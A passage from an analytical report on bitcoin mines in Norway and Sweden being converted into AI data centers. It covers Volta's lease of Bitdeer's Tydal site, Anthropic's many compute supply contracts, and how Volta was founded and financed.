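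The letter is not binding, and HIVE has not said what the lease would be worth. According to w.media's *HIVE Digital Technologies to acquire Boden Data Center in Sweden*, the upgrade toward Tier 3 was to begin after the purchase. HIVE's plans for Boden grew from 2,000 chips to as many as 12,000 in about a year, but most of that growth depends on a tenant that can still withdraw.

HIVE's plan also leaves a wider gap between total and usable power than Bitdeer's. The ratio at Boden is 32 to 25, or 1.28, compared with 1.10 at Tydal. HIVE may be holding some power in reserve, so 1.28 isn't necessarily the site's PUE, but the higher ratio means fewer chips per megawatt of grid connection.

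### Bitzero in Namsskogan

The closest match to Tydal is a mine in Namsskogan, farther north in Trøndelag, that belongs to the Canadian-listed company Bitzero. In May 2026, the AI infrastructure company OneQode announced a binding letter for a 15-year lease of 110 megawatts there (OneQode, 2026). OneQode expects to start up the first equipment in the first half of 2027. Rallies' *Bitzero Secures US$2.6 Billion Lease, Advances 110 MW Norway Campus* values the lease at $2.6 billion.

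That is about $1.6 million per megawatt a year. Volta's rent averages $2.2 million per gross megawatt, so even if OneQode's 110 megawatts are also gross, OneQode would pay over a quarter less per megawatt than Volta. The location may account for some of the difference. Tydal's electrical capacity was also already in place, while Bitzero still has to build much of what it has promised.

Namsskogan was a 40-megawatt site in December 2025, according to *Kevin O'Leary's Bitzero Signs 10MW PPA in Norway* (Oladimeji, 2025). By June 2026, Bitzero was working on the substation and on foundations for two new 60-megawatt transformers. The project is therefore as much an expansion as a conversion, and it lacks the main advantage of converting an old mine. According to Data Center Map's *Bitzero Namsskogan*, the site still houses Bitzero's own mining machines, and a second phase would bring it to 315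 megawatts.

### Molde, and the conversions that stalled

Bitdeer's other Norwegian mine, at Molde, has a capacity of 84 megawatts and was still mining bitcoin at the end of July 2026. Bitdeer described a conversion there as in "early assessment". It had not announced a customer or date, and was considering the site for its own AI cloud rather than for a tenant like Volta.

| Site | Owner | Capacity | AI customer | Status by the end of July 2026 |
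|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tydal, Norway | Bitdeer | 180 MW planned | Volta, announced in August | Under construction |
| Namsskogan, Norway | Bitzero | 40 MW in 2025, 110 MW planned | OneQode, binding letter | Substation work under way in June |
| Boden, Sweden (larger site) | HIVE | 32 MW | Unnamed, non-binding letter | Purchase approved, conversion planned |
| Boden, Sweden (smaller site) | HIVE | 7 MW | None named | Upgrade announced |
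| Molde, Norway | Bitdeer | 84 MW | None | Still mining |

Bitdeer had more trouble in the United States. At Wenatchee, in Washington state, it had removed the mine and was receiving equipment for an AI data center when it decided to change the design to suit newer Nvidia chips. In July it no longer gave a completion date for the site. It also redesigned its project at Knoxville, Tennessee, to serve larger customers, and moved completion to the third quarter of 2027. Both sites were meant for Bitdeer's own cloud, so Bitdeer had to choose the chips as well as build the halls. At Tydal it had settled on Vera Rubin before construction began, but a later generation of chips could force a similar redesign of the 47 megawatts that still had no tenant.

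## Anthropic's compute suppliers, late 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic had customers but needed power, which the Nordic miners were looking to sell. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It rose from about $9 billion at the end of that year to more than $30 billion by early April 2026, according to the company statements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By September 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

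Around the end of 2025, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth nearly three times as much, though over a longer period. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to unexpected demand for Cowork and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled in just over three months, but converting a bitcoin mine into a data center takes at least nine months, even if the mine already has a grid connection.

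### What the shortage cost

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Some of that improvement probably came from making fuller use of machines Anthropic was already paying for, which can't continue once those machines are at full capacity.

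In the third quarter, revenue reached $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, and had $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching program. Anthropic would have broken even if the short-term compute had cost about 11% less.

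Anthropic has linked heavier use of Claude to pressure on its infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Deal Disclosures Clear the $10 Billion Mark* (2026). It also told prospective investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* (2026). A company selling shares has a reason to describe demand as unlimited, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid $5.0 billion for expensive compute in a single quarter if it had cheaper capacity idle.

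### The supply agreements

The largest agreements are with companies that design their own AI chips. Amazon supplies Trainium chips, and Google supplies TPUs (tensor processing units), which it develops with Broadcom. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 from Google and Broadcom. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the Google and Broadcom figure at 5 gigawatts. Parekh's total of 11 gigawatts for Amazon and Google fits the higher figure better, because subtracting Amazon's 5 leaves 6 for Google. The extra gigawatt would be the roughly 1 gigawatt of TPUs that Anthropic and Google announced in October 2025.

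Most of the other suppliers rent out Nvidia chips. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has grown from $30 billion to $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX agreement grew faster. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

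Anthropic also uses sites that belong to other current or former bitcoin miners. The arrangement at Hut 8's Louisiana campus resembles the one at Tydal, with Hut 8 leasing the building to Fluidstack, a cloud company that runs the data center for Anthropic. The Louisiana site probably uses TPUs, since Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that a financing vehicle is buying them for Anthropic's use in Louisiana, Texas, New York and Indiana. TeraWulf's agreement in Kentucky is a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

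Two of the smaller contracts are close to Volta's in size. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, according to Akamai filings cited in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The other contract is a $13.7 billion deal with Rum Group, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group*.

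A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the sources. The values for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are minimums Anthropic owes over the whole contract period.

| Date | Supplier | Chips | Megawatts | Value | Start and length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Google | TPU | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Nov 2025 | Fluidstack (Texas, New York) | TPU (reported) | – | $50 billion | – | Parekh, Augment |
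| Nov 2025 | Microsoft | Nvidia | About 1,000 | $44.9 billion | Nov 2026 to May 2033 | Sean, KSL |
| Dec 2025 | Hut 8, through Fluidstack (Louisiana) | TPU (reported) | 245 at first | $7.0 billion for the building | 2027, 15 years | Hut 8's announcement |
| Apr 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPU | 3,500 or 5,000 | $121.3 billion to Google, $161.2 billion in Broadcom-related leases | 2027 for the new TPUs | Sean, KSL, InterCapital |
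| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5,000 | $110.0 billion | 2026, 10 years | KSL, InterCapital |
| Apr 2026 | CoreWeave | Nvidia | – | $6.8 billion (reported) | Several years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| May to Oct 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia | – | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Forlini |
| Jul 2026 | TeraWulf (Kentucky) | – | 401 | – | 2027 and 2028, 20 years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Aug 2026 | Volta (Tydal) | Nvidia | 133 | $10 billion | Halls due from Dec 2026, 6 years (reported) | Volta, and Bloomberg for the customer and length |
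| Aug 2026 | Lambda and Nscale | Nvidia | At least 460 | $80 billion | 6 years | Parekh |
| By Sep 2026 | AMD | AMD | – | Over $20 billion | – | KSL |
| By Nov 2026 | Akamai | – | – | $11.6 billion | 7 years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| 2026 | Rum Group | – | – | $13.7 billion (reported) | 6 years | The Information |

The rows can't simply be added together. Google's minimum covers all of Anthropic's spending on Google's cloud, so it may overlap with the October 2025 agreement, and the financing vehicle's chips may be running in Fluidstack's buildings. The $80 billion for Lambda and Nscale probably covers more than the 460 megawatts the two companies have disclosed. Otherwise, Anthropic would be paying them about $174 million per megawatt over six years, more than twice what it pays Volta.

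### How large the Volta contract is

Published totals for Anthropic's compute deals range from $517 billion to $901 billion because they count different things. The Information counted $517 billion and at least 14.8 gigawatts in agreements announced since October 2025, often using their maximum value. Reuters's total of $518 billion, from the confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, is similar only by coincidence. It covers just six partners (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX's xAI subsidiary) and leaves out Volta and every other neocloud.

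Anthropic published the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in the following weeks. The 10 November amendment gives the highest total for compute commitments, $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Published | Total | What it counts | $10 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
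| 6 September | $517 billion | Announced deals since October 2025 | 1.9% |
| 29 September | $518 billion | Six partners in the draft prospectus | 1.9% |
| 26 October | $542 to $567 billion | Future compute and infrastructure, per Forlini | 1.8% |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven service and lease agreements, per Tully | 1.6% |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, per Rijo | 1.1% |
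| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | 1.1% |

(Forlini says that Anthropic signed $417 billion of these deals on 31 December 2025. She has probably misread the date, since the big agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom date from April 2026.)

The Volta contract is therefore between 1% and 2% of the money, whichever total is used. Its share of the power is smaller, since Tydal's 133 gross megawatts are 0.9% of the 14.8 gigawatts. Amazon's agreement could supply about 38 times as much power as Tydal. Volta's share of the money is about twice its share of the power partly because Amazon and Google, which account for most of the total, provide chips of their own design and don't have to pay Nvidia's price. Much of their capacity is also a maximum that they may never deliver.

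Google's minimum rose by $10.2 billion between the draft that Reuters saw in September and the amendment of 2 November, slightly more than the value of the whole Volta contract. Once SpaceX delivers everything Anthropic has ordered, it would receive as much in a little over three months as Volta would in six years. Volta's $10 billion launch depended on its contract with Anthropic, which has several other contracts of the same size or larger.

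Cape Fear Advisors compared the November prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found that the prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, whose contract is larger than Volta's. So if the prospectus doesn't name Volta either, that isn't evidence against Bloomberg's report that Anthropic is the customer.

### Speed

Anthropic's largest agreements deliver most of their capacity after 2026. Capacity from the Broadcom TPUs starts in 2027, and TeraWulf will deliver its building in stages across 2027 and 2028. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists Anthropic's payment commitments as $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. These figures exclude the most recent deals and any leases that have not begun.

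SpaceX fills much of the gap, and Anthropic would pay it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end the two agreements with 90 days' notice, given from January 2027 for the first and from March for the second, so all of the SpaceX capacity could be gone by the end of May.

Volta's schedule fits this gap well, because all its halls at Tydal are due by the end of March 2027. But Tydal is too small to replace SpaceX. Anthropic would pay Volta an average of $1.67 billion a year, less than 5% of what it would pay SpaceX at full delivery.

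That helps explain why Anthropic signs so many deals of this size. OpenAI, its main rival, told investors in April that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, so the biggest sites have more than one bidder. By dealing with Akamai, Rum Group and a startup in its first year, Anthropic can get capacity that a buyer looking only for gigawatt-scale sites would miss.

### Bargaining power and protection against delay

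Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and supply it with compute. They also buy and resell its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the three could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from its orders. A neocloud has no model of its own to favor. Anthropic can also cite its other offers when it negotiates its next contract with one of the big three.

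Anthropic has less leverage over contracts it has already signed. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it wrote, and the Amazon agreement has similar terms. In the September draft, the obligations to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and the Broadcom leases came to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion. This matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Tully puts the non-cancelable share of his larger total at 70%. His share is lower partly because the SpaceX agreements, which Anthropic can leave, have grown.

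Using many suppliers also protects against delay, though in a limited way. Suppose that a buyer divides its order equally among four suppliers, each with a 20% chance of being late for reasons of its own:

chance that all four are late = 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.2%

chance that at least one is late = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

With a single supplier, both figures would be 20%. On average a fifth of the order is late either way, but splitting it among suppliers makes a complete failure very unlikely and a partial one very likely. Anthropic can cope with partial failures more easily because it can slow down some work and keep Claude running.

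The calculation assumes that the delays have separate causes. But Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and Volta all depend on Nvidia, and a fault in a new generation of its chips could delay several of them together. Anthropic can reduce this risk by using Trainium and TPUs, but not by adding another neocloud, which is probably the best argument for having several kinds of chips.

### The work of using several kinds of chips

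All these chips mainly multiply large tables of numbers, but their designs differ. Nvidia's graphics chips are the most flexible and have the most existing software. A TPU passes numbers through a fixed grid of multipliers, which is efficient as long as the software keeps the grid full. Trainium has its own memory layout and programming tools. To get good performance, engineers have to rewrite the most heavily used code, called kernels, for each design, then check that the model's answers are still as good.

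In September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of worse answers from Claude to three faults, including one in the compiler that translates its code for TPUs. A company that uses only one kind of chip has fewer places to look for such a fault, but the fault would affect all its users.

Anthropic has built software that decides which work runs on which chips and in which cloud. Anthropic describes the system as the product of "years of significant investment", according to Forlini. The software now also covers AMD's graphics chips, so Anthropic uses four chip families instead of three. AMD has promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares.

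Even with such a system, the capacity isn't fully interchangeable. Mixing types of chips in one training run would leave the faster ones idle until the slower ones finished. If an Amazon site is late, Anthropic can move users to Google's chips fairly easily, but it would have to redo the preparation for a training run planned for Trainium. The Vera Rubin systems at Tydal should be easier to add than a new chip family, because Anthropic already runs Claude on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

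### Suppliers that are smaller than their contracts

Anthropic's rush for capacity has left it dependent on some companies that are small compared with what they have promised. Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of each contract by the supplier's revenue and got 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet. The figure was 39% for both Akamai and Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a British neocloud, the contract's yearly value is about 23 times its revenue.

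A supplier with a high ratio can't pay for the equipment out of its existing business and has to borrow against the Anthropic contract, but it won't necessarily fail. Volta must be in a similar position to Nscale.

Anthropic generally uses buildings and chips that other companies own. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

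A financing vehicle borrows about $35 billion to buy TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the borrowing. Nobody has reported that a company of Broadcom's size is guaranteeing Volta's loans.

Some of Anthropic's capacity therefore depends on loans that its suppliers have not yet obtained. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. If lenders began to doubt Anthropic's ability to pay, they could refuse to lend to many of its suppliers at once, and a long list of suppliers would not protect it.

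Anthropic can clearly pay in the near term. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It also had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its November listing, which raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The later years are harder, because Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that includes the first $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing.

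The contract with Volta adds little to that burden and is fairly short, at a reported six years. Anthropic takes on more of the long-term risk in a newer program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and dedicated data centers from partners. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, but its chip leases last only five. When those leases end, Anthropic will have to find new chips for the sites or pay for power it can't use, whereas at Tydal that problem falls to Volta.

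## How Volta was founded and funded, January to August 2026

Volta was about seven months old when it agreed to rent the halls at Tydal for at least ten years. Young (2026), in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic*, found in company filings that Ricard Boada Rafart, 33, had set up the company in January 2026 with £1 of share capital. Boada is the chief executive, and his co-founder, Sofia Gumuzio, heads corporate development. Both came from the infrastructure business of Brookfield, a large Canadian asset manager.

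The company applied for a British trade mark on 16 January, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/007* (2026), so Boada must have formed it in the first half of the month. He also left Brookfield in January, according to his LinkedIn profile.

Descriptions of Volta's headquarters vary, partly because its roughly 100 staff work in London, Palo Alto and New York and most of its best-known investors are American. Volta is legally an English company. The Maltese Commerce Department's *Extract from Register* (2026), which records a later trade mark application, lists the applicant as Volta Infrastructure Holdings Limited, company number 16953078 in England and Wales, at 66 Lincoln's Inn Fields in London. That is also the address of Farrer & Co, the law firm that handled the British trade mark application, so it doesn't show where the staff work. But UKTN's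 *Volta emerges from stealth with £7.4bn AI lab partnership* and Young both call the company London-based, and nothing in the register contradicts them.

Volta may not file its first accounts until the end of September 2027, according to Young. Until then, outsiders have to judge its finances mostly from what the company, its investors and its partners choose to publish.

### What the founders brought and what they bought

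At Brookfield, Boada worked on deals such as a $5 billion partnership with Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centers on site. In Brookfield's *Deal Debrief* (2025), Boada, listed as a senior vice president of infrastructure, discusses the firm's investment in Data4, a European data center developer.

Raghuram and Xu of Andreessen Horowitz credit Boada and Gumuzio with building Brookfield's AI infrastructure platform, which is probably too generous. Brookfield's *Sikander Rashid on How Compute Can Be Financed* names Rashid as the firm's global head of AI infrastructure. He discusses paying for compute with infrastructure investors' money, which is also the main idea behind Volta. The two founders seem to have built a company around an approach they knew from a larger team.

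They knew how to finance data centers and find power for them, but Volta also needed people who could run the chips. It got them from Genesis Cloud, a European cloud company that has rented out graphics chips since 2018 and has served more than 20,000 users, according to Raghuram and Xu. They write that Volta acquired the team, while StorageReview describes a purchase of the technology earlier in 2026. Genesis Cloud's software lets customers rent computing over the internet and manages clusters of bare-metal machines, which customers don't share. Serving thousands of separate users is different from running tens of thousands of chips for one AI lab, so the purchase doesn't show whether Volta can operate Tydal well.

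Volta also announced a pipeline of more than 1 gigawatt of "near-term" power in North America and Europe. The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* mentions planned sites in Texas and Wyoming and reports that the company has "locked up" the gigawatt. That is a much stronger claim than "pipeline", which developers often use for sites they are still negotiating. Tydal accounts for about 13% of the pipeline. Volta declined to answer Young's questions about the status of its projects.

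### The $300 million round

Volta raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion in its Series A, which is usually a startup's first large funding round after a smaller seed round. Sources disagree about who led it. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises a16z on Volta's US$300 Million Series A* (2026) names Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the technology investor Altimeter as leaders, and Nvidia, Dell and Matter as participants. Volta's press release also lists Azora and Nvidia as leaders, according to PYMNTS's *Volta Exits Stealth at $2.4 Billion Valuation to Build AI Infrastructure*.

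Latham & Watkins is the better source because it did the legal work for Andreessen Horowitz, and The Next Web names the same two leaders. Azora may have led the seed round, since StorageReview describes the four firms as leading the two rounds together. CFi.CN's *AI新贵Volta仅7月估值24亿 获100亿美元大单* (2026) gives $300 million as the total for both rounds, but Latham & Watkins gives that figure for the Series A alone.

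The "Dell" in the law firm's list is most likely Michael Dell's family office, which manages his personal wealth. Young and StorageReview both name the family office as an investor. Dell Technologies, the company he founded and runs, is Volta's supplier.

The investors' $300 million bought 12.5% of Volta if the $2.4 billion valuation includes the new money, or about 11% if it doesn't. Andreessen Horowitz also has influence through Volta's board. Young lists Raghuram and Xu as directors, so they were writing about a company they help to run.

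Before this, Andreessen Horowitz had largely stayed away from neoclouds. Raghuram told The Next Web that the firm changed its mind because of the founders' record in financing projects and securing power. Jamin Ball of Altimeter, which had just invested in the industry, predicted that it would see "so many dead bodies and so much consolidation eventually".

For a company with one announced customer, $2.4 billion is a high price. To earn that much from the Anthropic contract alone, Volta would have to keep 24 cents of every dollar after paying for the chips, the building, the power and the interest. The investors must expect more contracts. (Nscale, the other London neocloud that supplies Anthropic, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, also with money from Nvidia.)

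The $300 million would cover about one year of Volta's average rent at Tydal. It can pay for staff, software and the early costs of new sites, but Volta needs far more money from elsewhere to buy the chips.

### Azora's $5 billion program

Some of that money is supposed to come through Azora, a Spanish asset manager. On 4 August Volta announced an "AI Infrastructure Program" with Azora that is meant to provide $5 billion for AI data centers. StorageReview calls the money non-dilutive, meaning it goes into individual projects and doesn't reduce existing shareholders' stakes in Volta.

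It is less clear whether this money is equity or debt. Raghuram and Xu describe the program as project equity, with bank debt alongside it. Project equity is a share in a single project. Its owners get paid after the lenders, so they take the first losses and expect a higher return. The Next Web describes a pool of financing that Azora arranged from a mix of banks, which sounds like debt.

Raghuram and Xu are in a better position to know whether the $5 billion includes bank debt, but their wording leaves some doubt. Volta could build $20 billion of projects if the $5 billion is all equity and banks lend three dollars for each dollar of equity, but only $5 billion of projects if the figure includes the banks' share. If the debt is separate, the $5 billion of loans that Stanciuc reported JPMorgan was seeking in late August would be additional money.

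Azora manages a little over $20 billion, according to Volta, so a $5 billion program would equal nearly a quarter of that. Azora will probably have to raise much of the money from its clients. StorageReview and UKTN both say the program is for future data centers, and Raghuram and Xu discuss it separately from the Norwegian project, so it may not pay for Tydal at all.

### How the model works

Boada says compute should work "as reliably and invisibly as electricity", and Volta's slogan is "The Utility of Compute". The comparison applies best to the financing. An investor will build a power plant for a modest return if a reliable buyer has agreed to take the electricity for years, and Volta wants to pay for chips in the same way:

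1. Volta signs a customer that lenders trust, for several years. At Tydal this is Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's sources.
2. It secures a site with power. At Tydal it leases one from Bitdeer.
3. It raises money for the project, some of it as equity and most of it as project financing.
4. It buys the computers. For Norway it has chosen Dell's PowerEdge XE9812 servers.
5. It runs the cluster. The customer's payments cover the rent, the power and the loans, and the equity investors get what remains.

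In practice the steps overlap, because each party wants to see the others commit. Lenders want a signed customer and a site, the customer wants a delivery date, and the landlord wants proof that the tenant can pay. On 4 August Volta had contracts with its customer and its landlord, but the letters of credit for the rent still depended on conditions. Much of the founders' value is in getting the parties to sign in the right order.

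The interest rate matters because the computers cost so much. For a loan that a borrower repays in equal yearly amounts over *n* years at interest rate *r*:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

If Volta borrowed $100 million for six years, it would pay $21.6 million a year at 8% interest and $26.4 million, or 22% more, at 15%. (These rates are only examples.) A neocloud with cheaper loans can charge its customers less or keep the difference.

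### Between an owner and a broker

Some neoclouds are trying to own everything from the power supply to the chips. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced an agreement to buy the owner of a campus in West Virginia with up to 2,250 acres and the potential for more than 8 gigawatts of its own power. A neocloud that owns all of this needs more money upfront, but it has no landlord and keeps the land and power supply when the chips are out of date.

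A pure broker matches people who have chips with people who need them, takes a fee, and owns almost nothing. TensorDock is close to this model. Data Center Dynamics' *GPUaaS provider Voltage Park acquires GPU cloud marketplace TensorDock* describes it as a marketplace for graphics chips.

| | Neocloud that owns its buildings | Volta at Tydal | Pure broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Its own | Leased from Bitdeer | None |
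| Chips | Its own, usually with loans | Bought for the project, mostly with loans | Other companies' |
| Income | Rent for compute | Rent for compute | Fees |
| If the customer leaves | Has to refill its chips and building | Has to refill its chips and keep paying rent | Loses the fee |

Volta is a neocloud that leases its building. It has promised compute to Anthropic and at least ten years of rent to Bitdeer, and it is bound by both commitments, whereas a broker would only have introduced the two companies.

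Volta calls itself "fully vertically integrated" and says that it develops, finances, builds and operates data centers. That may describe its plans for Texas and Wyoming, but at Tydal, Volta handles the financing and operations, while Bitdeer owns the halls and has a contractor rebuilding them.

Volta also partly resembles a fund manager. If outside investors such as Azora put up most of a project's equity, they will be due most of the profit on its chips, and Volta's shareholders will depend more on whatever Volta earns for setting up and running the project. Volta's first trade mark application covered investment management as well as cloud services. This is weak evidence, because companies tend to claim more in these applications than they end up doing, but it fits the founders' background.

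### Will it help startups?

Raghuram and Xu call Volta "the neocloud for Little Tech", after their firm's campaign for policies that favor startups over the largest technology companies. They argue that AI startups have good ideas but can't get the chips to pursue them. Investors typically fund a startup for only 18 months at a time, but lenders want a five-year commitment. Big companies can make that commitment, so they get capacity first and pay less for it. Most large neoclouds sell to those same companies because doing so gets them cheaper loans.

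The loan example shows how much the length of the commitment matters. At 8% interest, a lender who wanted the whole $100 million back within 18 months would need payments of about $71 million a year, more than three times the payment on the six-year loan. No plausible cut in the interest rate would make up for that. The chips would still be worth something after 18 months, and Volta could rent them to someone else, but somebody has to take the risk that it won't find another customer.

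Volta offers the credit support itself, so a startup doesn't have to find a rich guarantor. This could be useful because a company with many customers can replace one that fails more easily than a lender can, at least while demand is strong. But someone still bears the risk and will want to be paid for it. In a general slump, many startups would fail at once, when Volta would have the most trouble replacing them.

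The first contract doesn't test any of this. Forkast gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, about 400 times Volta's. Anthropic is a startup only in being young and investor-funded. If it is the customer, it will probably use all of Volta's capacity at Tydal, leaving none there for smaller companies. The deal may even make things slightly harder for them, since Raghuram and Xu themselves complain that big buyers have taken much of this year's chip supply.

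They do include frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, among Volta's intended customers. They can also fairly say that a new company needs one strong customer before lenders will trust it with weaker ones. And Volta seems to be planning something for smaller customers. In August the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/033* (2026) published Volta's application for the name "Volta Cloud", which covers renting out graphics chips and cloud services. The Genesis Cloud software suits that business.

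Still, a16z's *Careers at Volta* describes the company as building data centers "for frontier AI customers", without mentioning startups. Volta faces the same financial pressure that led other neoclouds to big customers. It will have a good case for calling itself the neocloud for Little Tech once it rents a large amount of capacity to companies that lenders would otherwise have turned down.

### What Nvidia's partner status is worth

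Volta (2026) launched as an Nvidia Cloud Partner. Nvidia gives its partners technical help, standard designs and some joint marketing. For a new company, the main benefit is probably credibility. Volta has no track record for customers and lenders to examine, but they can see that Nvidia has accepted it and that it plans to use those designs.

The status is not a loan guarantee, and it doesn't by itself reserve chips. It also isn't very exclusive, since Bitdeer has it with only a small AI cloud. Nvidia's investment in Volta is a stronger endorsement, because Nvidia loses money if Volta fails.

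### The circular-investment objection

Nvidia and Michael Dell each own part of Volta, which buys Nvidia's chips and Dell's servers. The Next Web reports that Nvidia has made more than $40 billion of AI equity investments in 2026, and that critics call such arrangements circular. The critics worry that suppliers are funding their own sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is and could increase losses if AI disappoints.

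The sums invested in Volta are too small for this to explain much. Even if Nvidia had provided the entire $300 million, the money would have paid for only a small part of the equipment at Tydal, which must cost billions. Michael Dell's share of the round is smaller still.

Some of Nvidia's money could also return to it through Anthropic, Volta's customer. In November 2025 Nvidia, Anthropic and Microsoft announced that Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia may therefore have a stake in both Anthropic, which pays for the compute, and Volta, which supplies it. It also sells chips to Dell and to many of Anthropic's other suppliers. But Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than Nvidia's planned investment, so most of the money that reaches Volta should come from people and companies who pay to use Claude.

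Raghuram and Xu reply that Volta put together the Norwegian deal "without a hyperscaler or Nvidia backstop". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and a backstop is a promise to pay if the customer or the borrower can't. Broadcom has backstopped $29 billion of the debt that pays for Anthropic's TPUs. If Nvidia has made no such promise at Tydal, Volta's lenders, who don't profit from selling chips, have to rely on the project itself to repay them.

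This is a good reply to the charge that Nvidia is creating the demand, provided the loans arrive. But it doesn't address the risk that Nvidia, Dell and Volta's lenders could all lose money at once. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia and Dell would sell less, and both their investments and the chips securing the lenders' loans would lose value. Without a backstop, the lenders would have nobody else to cover their losses.

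## The 16-year lease between Bitdeer and Volta, August 2026

Volta signed a colocation lease for the site with Tydal Data Center. Bitdeer (2026) announced the lease on 29 June 2026, five weeks before Volta's public launch. It was not yet in force because it depended on conditions outside Bitdeer's control, including "certain external customer and supplier arrangements by the counterparty". The customer was presumably the AI lab and the supplier Dell.

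Without the conditions, Volta could have owed ten years of rent on halls it had no customer for. Bitdeer had to warn its investors that the lease might never take effect, and it couldn't tell them much else. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site* lists the tenant, capacity, length and price among the missing details.

Bitdeer expected the lease to take effect within a month and promised to publish the terms once it did. It published them on 4 August, about a week later than expected. The August announcement doesn't mention the June signing or say when the lease took effect. But The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026) treats both announcements as being about the same lease, and the release of the terms suggests that Volta had met the conditions.

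Bitdeer's shares fell about 7% on 29 June. On 4 August they rose 23% before the market opened, but by mid-morning they were up only 8%, at $12.24. Bitdeer had about 272 million shares at the end of June, so an 8% rise added roughly $250 million to its value. That is much less than the lease's $4.7 billion, but that figure is revenue spread over 16 years, and investors had already known for five weeks that a lease was coming.

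### What the rent covers

Volta pays Bitdeer a base rent and a service fee, which Bitdeer reports as one sum. It averages about $202 a month for each kilowatt of IT capacity:

121,000 kW × $202 × 12 months ≈ $293 million a year

$293 million × 16 years ≈ $4.7 billion

The calculation uses the contracted capacity, so Volta presumably owes the same rent if it leaves part of a hall empty.

Bitdeer calls the agreement a "modified gross" lease. It falls between a gross lease, where the landlord pays the building's running costs out of the rent, and a net lease, where the tenant pays them on top of the rent. Bitdeer pays the property tax, insurance and upkeep, and Volta reimburses it for the electricity.

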